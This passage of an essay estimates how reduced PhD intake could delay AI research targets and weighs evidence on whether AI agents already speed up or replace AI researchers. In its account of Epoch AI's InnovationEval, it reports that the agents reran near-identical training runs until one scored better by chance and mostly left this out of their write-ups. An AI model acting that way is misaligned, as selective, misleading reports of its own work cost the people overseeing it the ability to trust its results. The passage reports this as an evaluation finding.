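The next table uses the formula to show how much the target date matters. It assumes that the PhD intake stays 15 percent below its 2024 level, that the shortage of graduates begins in 2031, and that research effort is otherwise constant. In the middle column, researchers work for 30 years, so the shortage builds gradually and their number falls by half a percentage point a year relative to what it would have been. The last column is an extreme case in which the labs are 15 percent short of researchers from 2031 onward and cannot recruit anyone else.

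| Target year | Shortage builds up slowly | Labs lose 15% at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | None |
| 2032 | Under a day | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 2–3 weeks | 4 months |
| 2047 | 8 weeks | 7 months |

In the middle column, the delay grows with the square of the time since 2031 because the shortage both lasts longer and gets larger. This supports warnings that the damage will be invisible at first. Restoring the intake in 2030 would prevent about half of the delay to a target in 2047, but only about a fifth of the delay to one in 2040, because it would not replace the researchers lost from the five small classes.

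In both columns, the whole decline in intake is attributed to the cuts, although visa limits probably caused much of it. Counting only the 4.4 percent decline among American students in 2025 would reduce the longest delay in the table from seven months to two.

### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

AI R&D automation could reduce the delay by bringing the target forward, and it could also replace some of the missing researchers. Evidence is mixed on whether it has begun to bring the target forward.

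Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed an above-trend result from its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organization. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

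In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement can be reconciled with the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need a lot of help from AI just to keep improving at its old rate, so AI would be a major factor in its gains without any acceleration. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, and the interview included none.

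OpenAI's data show a much sharper change. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. The text in this case was OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

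The timing fits AI-assisted research, but also a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem let it use two years of human researchers' work at once, with plenty of spare computing power to apply it to. If gw is right, the jump is evidence of how much human researchers still contribute.

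Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is more confident that progress is accelerating. But he points out that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on, and that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that period, mainly because of later stages of training. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

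Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broader indexes of capability did not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers. A lower loss may therefore not lead directly to more useful models or more help for researchers.

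An earlier acceleration at Anthropic may also have a cause other than AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's doubling, because AI agents were too weak at the time. Both doublings may reflect the start of large-scale training for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

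*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. The paper's rough estimate of the gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, about 60 percent of what is needed, and the figure seems to be rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and says that two of the authors cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

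### Whether AI can replace the missing researchers

If AI doubles what each researcher can do, a lab with 3 percent fewer researchers still gets 3 percent less done than it otherwise would. The shortage matters less only if AI can do some of the research alone. If agents did half the research without supervision, losing 3 percent of the people would reduce the combined workforce by 1.5 percent.

The best recent test of AI models doing research unsupervised is Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training method. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen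 it.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and mostly left this out of their write-ups. A human researcher would have had to check everything they reported, which reduces the labour that such agents save.

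Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not match its results. The agents therefore had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

The test covers only one invention, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Most human researchers given the same budget would probably also have failed to invent something as good. A fairer comparison would give the same task to several human teams and count how many succeeded. But the result agrees with AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which distinguishes the open-ended work that makes up much of AI research from tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents now make progress.

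AI could even make a shortage of researchers more harmful for a time. If agents can run thousands of experiments but people have to choose the questions and check the answers, people become the scarce input. Google DeepMind's figure of 88 percent suggests its engineers are still in that position. A new PhD with good judgement about which experiments to run would be worth more to a lab with agents than to one without, as long as the lab had enough computing power for those experiments.

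What agents will be able to do when the missing students would have graduated matters more than what they could do in October 2026. The first small class is still about five years from finishing, and Owen and Bye report that recent models already score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates about a 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its two thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research by the end of 2027. In October, the lab's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon still listed both as not reached.

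The longest delays in the table therefore occur mostly in scenarios where automation progresses less than expected. If agents still need people to direct and check them in 2031, the decisive advances will probably come later, after the shortage of researchers has had time to grow. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its test, so the gap between agents and human researchers should be easier to judge well before 2031.
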